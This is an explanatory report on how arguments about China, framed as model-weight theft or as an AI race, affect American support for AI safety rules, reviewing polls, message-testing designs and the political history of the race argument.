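# The China argument and public support for AI safety measures: what polls and message tests show

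## How China is used in arguments about AI rules, and how opinion is measured

Americans on both sides of the debate over AI regulation tend to bring up China. Some warn that China may copy or steal American AI models, and conclude that the companies building them must guard them better. Others warn that China may overtake the United States, and conclude that the government should leave those companies alone. Pollsters, campaigns and advocacy groups have tried to find out which of these messages sways voters, and in which direction. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the groups ask about different policies and use different kinds of test.

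Researchers who study persuasion call such a message a frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. The theft frame is the message that China may steal American AI models, so developers must secure them. The race frame is the message that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. People who use the race frame often add that rules should therefore be few, but not everyone who accepts the premise draws that conclusion.

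### Who uses each frame

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In its simplest form, the theft frame rests on the fear of such copying. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in March 2025 that the government help raise security requirements at AI laboratories to stop adversaries from stealing from them, along with tighter export controls (CNAS, 2025). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the leading AI companies in autumn 2026 to ask about every known attempt to take their weights, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of these laboratories as its own responsibility.

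"Theft" also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This requires access to the product but not to the weights, so securing the weights does little to prevent it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have a federal agency write guidance against the practice. A survey respondent who hears that China is stealing American AI may be thinking of distillation or of stolen weights.

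President Trump is the most prominent user of the race frame. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that when the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Trump defended minimal regulation and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had warned in June that overregulation could make the country lose a lead of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Keeping the American lead has wider support than minimal regulation does. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that both parties favoured keeping the lead at a congressional hearing that same month.

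*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind the argument that the United States must not regulate AI because it must stay ahead of China: that a few months of extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that the speed gained would be worth more to national security than the safeguards lost. Abiri, a legal scholar, rejects all three, noting, for instance, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Few voters will have considered the argument in this detail, and short messages usually leave the assumptions unstated.

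Speakers sometimes combine the frames. Abiri recounts that in a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned both that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it militarily. China is also used to argue for broader regulation. According to an analysis summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), Chinese progress depends on the pace of American progress, so rules on American companies would slow both.

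### How the race frame entered Washington

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the news site Transformer, traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article dates the first notable use of that fear against regulation to 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI also cited competition with China when asking for a larger Pentagon budget for AI.

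Under President Biden, the race frame was used to support a more interventionist policy. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some of the people behind this policy were also worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still argues for export controls because he believes China must not build powerful AI first. Using the race frame therefore does not always mean opposing AI safety, whatever the frame's main use today.

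The use of China as an argument against AI rules grew in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the model's quality as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that summer, discouraged state regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, then raised more than $100 million, in part to oppose policies that it believes would help China.

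Transformer has a stake in this story. Its article draws on a paper whose authors consider the race overstated, and it names the site's main funder, Coefficient Giving, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, as a backer of institutions that shaped Biden's chip policy. The sequence of events does not depend on these ties, but the account of why companies talk about China is an interpretation, and Transformer grants that some companies sincerely believe what they say. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, gave a similar account in a text entered in the House record. It said that talk of a race raised support for faster development in both parties and helped those who invoked it resist stronger rules.

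A message about racing China can move voters even if China is not in fact racing. Transformer notes that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

### The rival messages

Advocates of safety rules can also use three other frames. The catastrophe frame is the message that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass death. Senator Bernie Sanders comes close to it when he urges companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. In *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, Phillips (2026) contrasts his plea with the China argument. The misuse frame is the message that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use AI to do harm. It overlaps with the theft frame when the hostile state is China, which makes some survey questions hard to classify. The accountability frame is the message that AI companies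 should meet standards and answer for the harm they cause. It doesn't depend on a foreign enemy or a belief in superintelligence.

### The policies pollsters ask about

The term "AI safety measures" loosely covers policies with different targets. Some are security requirements, which oblige a developer to protect its model's weights, and the computers that hold them, against unauthorised access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules for the most advanced models by the think tank CSIS, found such requirements in nearly all the frameworks it examined. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, would class the copying of weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control over a model.

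Export controls limit what American firms may sell or send abroad, such as advanced chips. They restrict trade, not how a company builds and tests its models. Rules on testing before release require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities or let the government check it. The Trump administration already reviews some models under an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Preemption is when a federal law bars states from making their own AI rules. Limits on development speed range from an agreed slowdown to a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

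The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on all of these in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). TIME describes AIPI, a nonprofit, as an advocate of a more cautious path in AI development.

| Measure | What respondents considered | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Strong cybersecurity at AI developers, to keep foreign governments out | 70% | 14% |
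| Export controls | Limits on sharing AI hardware and software with China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 16% |
| Testing before release | Required government review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Preemption | No state regulation, against state rules for now or indefinitely | 16% | 70% |
| Limit on speed | Temporary ban on more powerful systems, against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
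| Limit on speed | The same ban, against mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |

People who support one measure may not support another, even when asked about both on the same day. Republicans backed export controls more than Democrats did (72% to 61%), while Democrats were more likely to want the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards (67% to 61%). Congress also combines measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, so a voter could support one provision but not the other.

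The 70% support for security requirements also needs careful interpretation because the question included a reason for the policy. As printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it combined the requirement and its purpose, preventing foreign governments from obtaining American technology, in a single sentence. That purpose closely resembles the theft frame, and the result doesn't show how many respondents would have supported the same requirement if the question had given a different reason or none.

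### Five ways to test a message

A rating question asks people to judge one thing at a time. For example, a pollster might ask, "How important is it that the government protect American AI models from Chinese theft: extremely, very, somewhat or not at all important?" Pollsters can use the ratings to rank concerns. In an Associated Press–NORC poll of September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents can rate everything highly without giving anything up or committing to a policy. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), but it is unknown how many of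 them would vote for a legal limit. Pollsters also can't use a rating question to measure the effect of a message, because every respondent hears the same words.

In a forced-choice question, respondents pick one of two opposed statements, usually with a "not sure" option. A pollster might offer "America should test AI models for safety even if China catches up" and "America should keep its lead over China even if that means fewer tests". This format reveals priorities that ratings hide. It also gives the pollster considerable influence over the result, because support for an option depends on the alternative. In AIPI's survey, the ban won easily against no regulation but lost by three to one against safeguards, though its terms were the same in both questions. A forced choice is also based on the premise that the trade-off exists, so someone who thinks safety tests would not reduce America's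 lead has no accurate answer.

Campaigns often use a before-and-after test, in which the same people answer the same question before and after they hear an argument. Suppose 60% of a sample support security requirements, and 68% support them after everyone reads a paragraph about Chinese hackers. Part of that eight-point rise may have nothing to do with the hackers. Some people will have changed their answer because they had time to think or guessed what the pollster wanted, and any paragraph on the subject might have had the same effect. When respondents hear several arguments in a row, the earlier ones have already influenced them by the time they hear the later ones.

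The randomised survey experiment deals with this problem. A computer randomly assigns 3,000 respondents to read about Chinese theft, the race with China, or something irrelevant, and all then answer the same question on security requirements. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average except in what they read. The estimated effect of a message is support in the group that read it minus support in the group that read the irrelevant text. If those figures are 66% and 60% for the theft message, its estimated effect is six points. With groups of a thousand, a gap of three points could easily be luck. Of the five designs, only this one supports a claim about cause. That claim is limited to the effect of one text, read once and with no opposing reply, on an opinion given minutes later, and a real campaign differs in all these respects.

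Dial tests come from advertising and political consulting. In one, thirty voters might watch a one-minute speech and turn a dial between 0 and 100 to rate it as they listen. The average might rise when the speaker mentions Chinese spies and fall at the words "new federal agency". Speechwriters use the results to decide which phrases to keep. The group is too small to represent the electorate, and a high rating is weak evidence of persuasion because the lines listeners like most may be ones they already agreed with.

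### What the evidence has to settle

There are three main views on how mentioning China affects support for AI safety measures. One is that fear of Chinese theft wins support for security requirements, including from voters who would otherwise dismiss them as red tape. Another is that any mention of China makes people think of a race, which shifts support toward speed and lighter rules whatever the speaker intended. A third is that safety advocates would do better to talk about catastrophe, misuse or accountability, and should leave China to their opponents.

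More than one of these views can be true at once. A message about theft might raise support for guarding model weights but lower support for a pause among the same listeners, and a poll that covered only one of these policies would miss the other effect. A China message could also raise support and still be the wrong choice if a message about corporate accountability would have raised it more among the same voters.

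## The view that concern about China wins support for security rules

Advocates who want AI companies to guard their models better have a practical reason to talk about China. Republicans and others who distrust regulation tend to ask what a new rule will cost business, but many of them also see defence against hostile states as the government's first duty. The argument is that if advocates present a cybersecurity requirement as protection against Chinese spies, these people will judge it as a defence measure.

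Anyone who wants America to win a race in AI should also care about security, because a lead is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the winning model. On this view, security rules are part of winning the race. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that the leading laboratories expect to build the most powerful weapon in American history, yet measure their security against that of "random tech startups". He expects them to face the full force of Chinese espionage.

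If the China argument works, it should work well with Republicans, who care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader. Republicans may therefore be open to a message about China, but the survey doesn't show whether that message would lead them to support security rules or faster AI development.

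### Who makes the case

The most direct testimony comes from people who have tried the argument on politicians. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 post by staff of the company AE Studio, describes months of meetings with Republican policymakers and senior congressional staff. (Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.) The AE Studio team began by explaining how little developers understand the inner workings of their own models. According to the post, adding examples of weak security at major laboratories and of Chinese theft "particularly drove home the urgency". The team found their listeners sceptical of regulatory overreach but increasingly willing to engage.

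The persuaders are reporting their own success, and they had no comparable set of meetings in which they left China out. Their account also contains little about rules. The lawmakers' own proposals included more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon, and the post supports "lightweight governance" over restrictive regulation. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post written before Trump returned to office, similarly recommends "leaning into" the overlap between AI safety and national security. Its example is closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, which could reduce smuggling to China while teaching the government skills it would need for AI safety.

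Other advocates connect the foreign threat to legislation. In early 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the advocacy arm of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), argued that Congress should pass a law because powerful AI needs safeguards and must not fall into the wrong hands. He was commenting on AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), which reported that 69% of likely voters in ten closely contested House districts gave priority to keeping AI from America's enemies and that 81% preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation. Beall links the two findings, but the poll did not test whether wanting to keep AI from enemies makes voters more likely to support guardrails.

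Conservatives also use the theft frame without prompting from safety groups. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. He wanted the government to act before these threats grew. A month later, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Anthropic called for stricter export controls and better protection against Chinese theft to strengthen American leadership. So people whom Republicans are likely to trust use the frame, and so does at least one company that would have to follow the rules.

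### The 2024 poll and its careful option

AIPI's June 2024 survey was long the best-known polling evidence for this view. The institute interviewed 1,040 Americans and weighted the sample by education, gender, race and 2020 vote, with a stated margin of error of 3.4 points. TIME reported that a majority supported stricter security practices at AI companies and that voters worried China might steal the most powerful models. In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support for the ban was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats.

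The poll predates DeepSeek's R1, Trump's second term and nearly all the models that now worry Congress. But opinion on exports, at least, appears to have changed little. AIPI found 63% support for a similar ban in January 2025, and 64% support for limits on sharing AI hardware and software in June 2026.

Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible so that America would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The result therefore doesn't show that voters chose caution over the race with China, since the careful option could appeal both to a voter who wanted above all to beat China and to one who had never thought about China but disliked haste.

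Another question in the same survey presented competition with China as a reason to build AI faster. Half of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Caution still won by more than two to one, but with the support of half the sample, compared with three quarters of each party for the careful approach in the earlier question. The difference should not be attributed entirely to how the question used China, because stopping every country from building powerful AI is a far more drastic policy than holding back dangerous tools.

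An AIPI poll run a few weeks later shows the same pattern. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that voters favored keeping Americans safe from AI over keeping the country ahead of China, by a margin of 15 points. They favored more secure models that would guard against Chinese competition over less secure ones that might protect free speech, by a margin of 43 points. Robertson concluded that voters were much more worried about China in the second case. That may be so, but free speech was also a weak alternative, since just 31% of Trump voters accepted the argument that open models would remedy political bias. The margins show at least that mentioning China can increase support for the cautious option when the question presents caution as the way to resist China.

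### When the question is about theft

In January 2025, AIPI surveyed 1,228 people for Transformer and asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI "to protect this technology from theft by foreign adversaries". Theft was almost the only reason given for the standards. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 68% were in favour and 9% opposed.

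The next question asked about the same requirements but included arguments for and against them. Supporters said the requirements would protect vital systems from adversaries like China, and opponents called them burdensome regulation that would deter innovation. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 64% agreed with the supporters and 15% with the opponents. The argument against regulation thus reduced support very little, as believers in the theft frame would predict. But the pollster added China and the objection at the same time, so the figures cannot show whether mentioning China limited the loss of support.

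Republicans supported the standards about as much as Democrats did, at 66% against 68%, and after hearing both arguments, 64% of each party supported them. The parties also agreed on a broader measure that did not involve foreign theft. Given a choice between no regulation and a system in which a government board would have to certify a model before release, 74% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats chose the board. The agreement on the standards may therefore not be a success for the China argument, even though regulation usually divides the parties.

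The table shows the share of respondents who supported each of five measures, taken from the question-by-question results of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Three of the measures have a security rationale, and the institute described the other two as safety measures in its questions.

| Measure | Threat mentioned in the question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
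| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Foreign governments obtaining AI technology | 70% | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% | 61% | 72% | 59% |
| National-security testing by government experts | Cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, with no country named | 59% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Formal safety review before release | "Serious risks" | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
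| Mandatory safety tests before release | Large-scale harm, "bad actors" and adversaries | 71% | 72% | 72% | 69% |

Republicans support all three security measures more than Democrats do, by eleven points on export controls, nine on national-security testing and six on cybersecurity. The AI Policy Institute notes that Republican support is higher on security and competitiveness. These gaps are encouraging but modest evidence for the theft frame. With roughly 350 respondents in each party, a six-point gap could be due to chance, and a nine-point gap is borderline. The gaps also nearly disappear when the AI Policy Institute (2026) sorts the same answers by 2024 vote. Among Trump voters, 71% supported cybersecurity requirements and 66% supported export controls, compared with 70% and 64% of Harris voters.

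Age mattered far more than party. Support for the cybersecurity requirements rose from 53% among voters under 35 to 79% among those 65 and over, and support for export controls rose from 49% to 73%. The theft frame may therefore be less persuasive to young voters than to voters of either party.

The polling firm Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 83% were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans, and 77% supported federal tests for national-security risks. In AIPI's survey a month later, only 65% of Republicans supported such tests.

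The difference is most likely due to Trump. ARI's question described the tests as a plan that President Trump was considering, and it included no objection. AIPI's question left him out and quoted critics who feared government influence over private companies. ARI also asked about Trump's remark that AI needs safeguards to prevent uncontrolled agents from undermining the economy, and 89% of Republicans agreed with it, though it mentions no foreign enemy. Trust in the messenger may explain some of the support that advocates attribute to fear of China. When the poll mentioned neither Trump nor a rival state, 71% of Republicans still said that the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, the same share that AIPI found for the requirement it presented as protection against theft.

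### Do security measures outperform safety measures?

In AIPI's 2026 survey, a measure with a security rationale had less support than a plain safety measure, the opposite of what we would expect if the foreign threat were what made rules acceptable. Asked whether they supported or opposed each measure, 59% of respondents backed national-security testing and 71% backed a bill to make companies run safety tests before release. The safety bill had more support even among Republicans, by 72% to 65%, and among Democrats the gap was sixteen points.

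The comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions differ in much more than their label. In national-security testing, government experts examine the models, while the bill would have companies conduct the tests, so people who dislike government involvement had a reason to prefer the bill. The bill's question also includes supporters' argument that testing would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, whereas the question on national-security testing doesn't mention adversaries. Respondents also reached the bill twenty questions later, after considering statements about losing control of AI and about a guaranteed off switch.

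The question immediately after the one on national-security testing allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. It was about a formal safety review of advanced models before release, and it included similar objections about government control and slower innovation but mentioned no foreign enemy. Republicans supported the two measures almost equally (66% for the safety review and 65% for national-security testing), while Democrats supported the safety review more, by 64% to 56%. On this evidence, presenting a measure as national security gains no Republican support and may lose some Democrats. But the safety-review question also included an appealing comparison with other products that affect public safety, and respondents had just answered a question on nearly the same subject.

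AIPI mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings, in describing its methods, but it does not appear to have used one here. The published results mark the questions that only some people answered, and the questions on national-security testing and the safety bill are not marked. Only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of the theft frame, and nobody has published one that describes the same security requirement with and without foreign thieves. Dial tests with conservative listeners cannot isolate that effect.

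Defenders of the frame can fairly object that averages don't test its purpose, which is to win over the minority of voters who don't already support rules of some kind. That minority was small in the June 2026 survey, where 8% preferred no regulation to regulatory guardrails. If a large share of them backed cybersecurity requirements against foreign governments, it would be good evidence that the theft frame persuades people whom other arguments don't. The published tables don't show this because they break down answers by party, vote, age and similar traits, but not by answers to other questions. AIPI could check, although the group contains only about eighty people, who came from online panels that anyone can join.

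### Denying China technology and regulating American laboratories

Much of the polling on China concerns exports, and advocates sometimes treat it as support for security rules in general. The clearest recent example is a survey by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to prohibit all sales of advanced AI chips to China. YouGov interviewed 1,000 people in early May 2026. Respondents first chose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting the sale, with an argument given for each. They then considered a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. In the combined answers, 58% wanted to prohibit every sale, 33% would sell only the older chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced ones. Support for a full ban was 67% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats.

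The public seems to treat AI chips as a special case in policy toward China. American Compass found no other China policy with such broad agreement. Democrats leaned toward welcoming Chinese investment, for example, while most Republicans wanted to prevent it. Two thirds of respondents hoped Trump would seek more economic cooperation at the coming summit in Beijing, and 12% wanted a hard line. Even among those who took the tougher position on every issue, 55% favoured cooperation.

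In the same survey, people who opposed at least some chip sales also picked the argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Another 18% chose the argument that China lures American companies in, steals their technology and pushes them out, and 17% chose the argument about the race. This suggests that theft is not the strongest argument about China, though the theft argument here was about China's treatment of American companies in its market, not about the copying of a model's weights.

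The American Compass survey did not ask about rules for American laboratories, which is its most important omission for this debate. A ban on chip sales reduces chipmakers' revenue and Chinese buyers' access to computing power, whereas a security requirement obliges an American AI developer to spend money, restrict its staff's access and perhaps submit to inspection. Someone can consistently favour the ban as foreign policy and reject the requirement as interference in business. Export bans appeal even to groups with no interest in stricter domestic rules. In a poll by the industry group TechNet, 62% supported banning exports of AI products to hostile countries, according to Axios' *Americans see AI as competitive advantage* (2024), and the same share wanted companies and the government to work together on responsible AI.

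A second AIPI poll, of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026, found support of at least four to one for each of three bills on AI chips. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concludes that voters consistently put security first when a question sets it against commercial innovation. Two other results support him. Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies beat faster innovation by 67% to 21%, and restricting chip sales for national security beat selling more technology abroad by 64% to 25%. But this poll has the same gap as the first. Every measure in it concerned what leaves the country, and the questions on the bills contained no arguments against them.

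The party figures for the three bills give a hint about the effect of naming China. In the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), only the question on the MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on chipmaking equipment, named China. The others referred to "banned countries" and "countries of concern". Republican support was highest for the MATCH Act, at 77%, against 72% and 68% for the others. Support among independents was lowest for the MATCH Act, at 50%, against 61% and 54%. Naming China may have increased support among Republicans but not independents, or independents may have disliked telling allies what to do.

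AIPI's June 2026 survey, in which the same people considered export controls and cybersecurity requirements for developers, comes closest to a direct comparison. Overall, 64% supported export controls and 70% supported the cybersecurity requirements. Among Republicans, the figures were 72% and 71%. This is reassuring for advocates, since the public does not seem to object when the duty falls on American companies. However, the totals don't show how many people supported both measures, which could be anywhere from 34% to 64% of all voters and from 43% to 71% of Republicans.

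In AIPI's January 2025 survey, respondents chose between two approaches to keeping a lead over China. Export controls and security requirements, to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly, won by 45% to 25% over subsidies and limited regulation to speed up American development, with 30% unsure. Republicans split 45% to 27%. This is probably the best single result for the view that concern about China can favour security over deregulation, because both options were presented as ways to stay ahead of China. But the winning option combined trade restrictions with security requirements, so a respondent who cared only about exports had to choose the same answer as one who wanted rules for laboratories.

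Even voters who are fully convinced by warnings about Chinese theft may support only security rules. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still release a model that helps people build biological weapons, or one that its own developers cannot control. Fear of Chinese theft is a reason to secure a model, but not to test it before release or to build the next one more slowly.

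## The view that the China argument moves people toward speed and fewer rules

Worry about Chinese spies gives people a reason to want American models better guarded, but people who worry about a Chinese lead may want American companies to work faster and see every rule as a delay. Opponents of regulation and some safety advocates both believe that talk of China mostly makes people want speed. The opponents therefore expect the argument to help them and spend money on it, while those advocates want their own side to be wary of the subject, even when the message is about theft.

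### Why opponents of regulation rely on it

Framing AI as a race with China makes the drawbacks of a rule look larger. Six months of extra testing would cost a company with no foreign rival some revenue, but if a Chinese company is six months behind, the same delay seems to erase the country's lead. Voters can accept this reasoning and still think AI is dangerous, as long as they think a Chinese lead would be worse. The investor Marc Andreessen made this comparison in an essay that Transformer quotes, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, applied similar reasoning to the armed forces when he said, according to Lawfare, that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

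Andreessen has also said that two private conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington could go differently depending on whether China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). By his account in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, policymakers who had favoured regulation began to talk about helping American companies beat the Chinese.

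Critics of the industry agree with Andreessen about the argument's effect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, said in an interview for the Responsible Statecraft article that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". But he was inferring that the argument works from the fact that lobbyists use it, and lobbyists can be wrong about what works. Andreessen has money at stake. All three were also talking mainly about Washington, where policymakers hear from donors and defence officials far more than voters do.

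Members of Congress have used the argument against state AI laws in particular. In *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, its summary of a 2025 proposal to discourage such laws, the Senate Commerce Committee warned that America could lose its dominance to China unless Congress acted soon. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", according to Lawfare. Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group that supports a single federal standard, planned a national television ad arguing that conflicting state rules would let Democrats shape AI policy and cede innovation to China, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

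The China argument can support almost any request. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, and did so in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

### Why some safety advocates want less talk of China

Safety advocates who object to the China argument fear that listeners will accept its premise but draw their own conclusion. Someone who hears that China wants American AI badly enough to steal it may decide that the United States should guard its models, or that it should build better ones as fast as it can. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew both conclusions. In the same series of essays, he complained about poor security at the AI laboratories and, as Transformer notes, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China.

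Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" wins government support but also gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. Three months later, the top recommendation of a congressional commission on China was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare. The recommendation shows how strongly the race frame can influence official thinking, but not that warnings about theft or safety contributed to it.

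Other warnings are about the argument's effect on cooperation. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at the conference said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. When Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists in Washington to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies the race narrative, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the contest it describes.

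An American opinion poll can help test whether hearing about China makes American voters favour speed, but it can't settle whether such language makes Chinese officials less cooperative.

### The McLaughlin survey

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* provides the most direct evidence for that claim. In May 2024, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online for the project and asked them the same question before and after presenting the China argument.

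McLaughlin first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Most (66%) preferred limits, while 19% preferred speed and 15% were unsure. Respondents then read that China and its ruling Communist Party could take the world lead in AI if America slowed down, and were asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. On this question, 43% chose China becoming the leader, 36% chose rapid American development, and 22% didn't know.

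The two countries could agree to slow down together. McLaughlin next asked how much people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international limits on AI. Seventy-four percent had no trust in it, 14% had some, and 4% had a great deal. Respondents who had just said they had no trust had reason to think limits would bind only Americans.

When McLaughlin repeated the opening question, 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and 50% wanted limits. The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Among people who took a side, the share choosing limits fell from 78% to 60%.

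| Group | As quickly as possible, before and after | Limits, before and after | Lead for limits in points, before and after | Saw China's leadership as the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% | 47 → 17 | 43% |
| Republicans | 19% → 35% | 66% → 50% | 47 → 15 | 47% |
| Democrats | 24% → 36% | 64% → 50% | 40 → 14 | 37% |
| Independents | 14% → 26% | 67% → 51% | 53 → 25 | 45% |
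| Generation Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% | 21 → 18 | 23% |
| Millennials | 25% → 33% | 60% → 50% | 35 → 17 | 41% |
| Generation X | 16% → 36% | 65% → 46% | 49 → 10 | 44% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% | 59 → 22 | 49% |

Support for speed rose by similar amounts across party lines, by 16 points among Republicans and by 12 among both Democrats and independents. Democrats moved even though more of them saw rapid American development (41%) than China (37%) as the greater risk. Opponents of regulation could reasonably take this as a sign that the argument also persuades voters who don't already see China as the main danger.

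Age made a much larger difference. The youngest voters hardly changed their answers, while the lead for limits fell by 39 points among Generation X voters and by 37 among baby boomers and older voters.

### How much of the change China explains

The change is too large to be sampling error, since McLaughlin gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for the survey of 2,000 people. But the survey had no control group. McLaughlin could have asked another thousand people the same question twith, say, two questions about AI in schools in between. If support for speed had risen by five points in that group, only about nine of the fourteen points could be attributed to the China argument. Researchers who tested arms-race messages in 2018 did include a control group.

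Respondents could also guess what the pollster wanted. The two questions between the first and the last both presented China as a danger, and the last repeated the first almost word for word, with "Now" added at the start. Some people may have changed their answer to stay consistent with what they had just said about China. They also heard no counterargument, such as that Chinese developers learn from American progress or that safety tests might take little time, though they would probably hear one in a real campaign.

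The answers by age are the best evidence that the content of the argument mattered. Only 23% of Generation Z thought a Chinese lead was the greater risk, and only 30% had no trust at all in the Chinese Communist Party, compared with 89% of the oldest group. If simply asking the question again had caused the shift, young people should have shifted too. Black and Hispanic voters, who were also less worried than average about a Chinese lead, shifted somewhat less than white voters.

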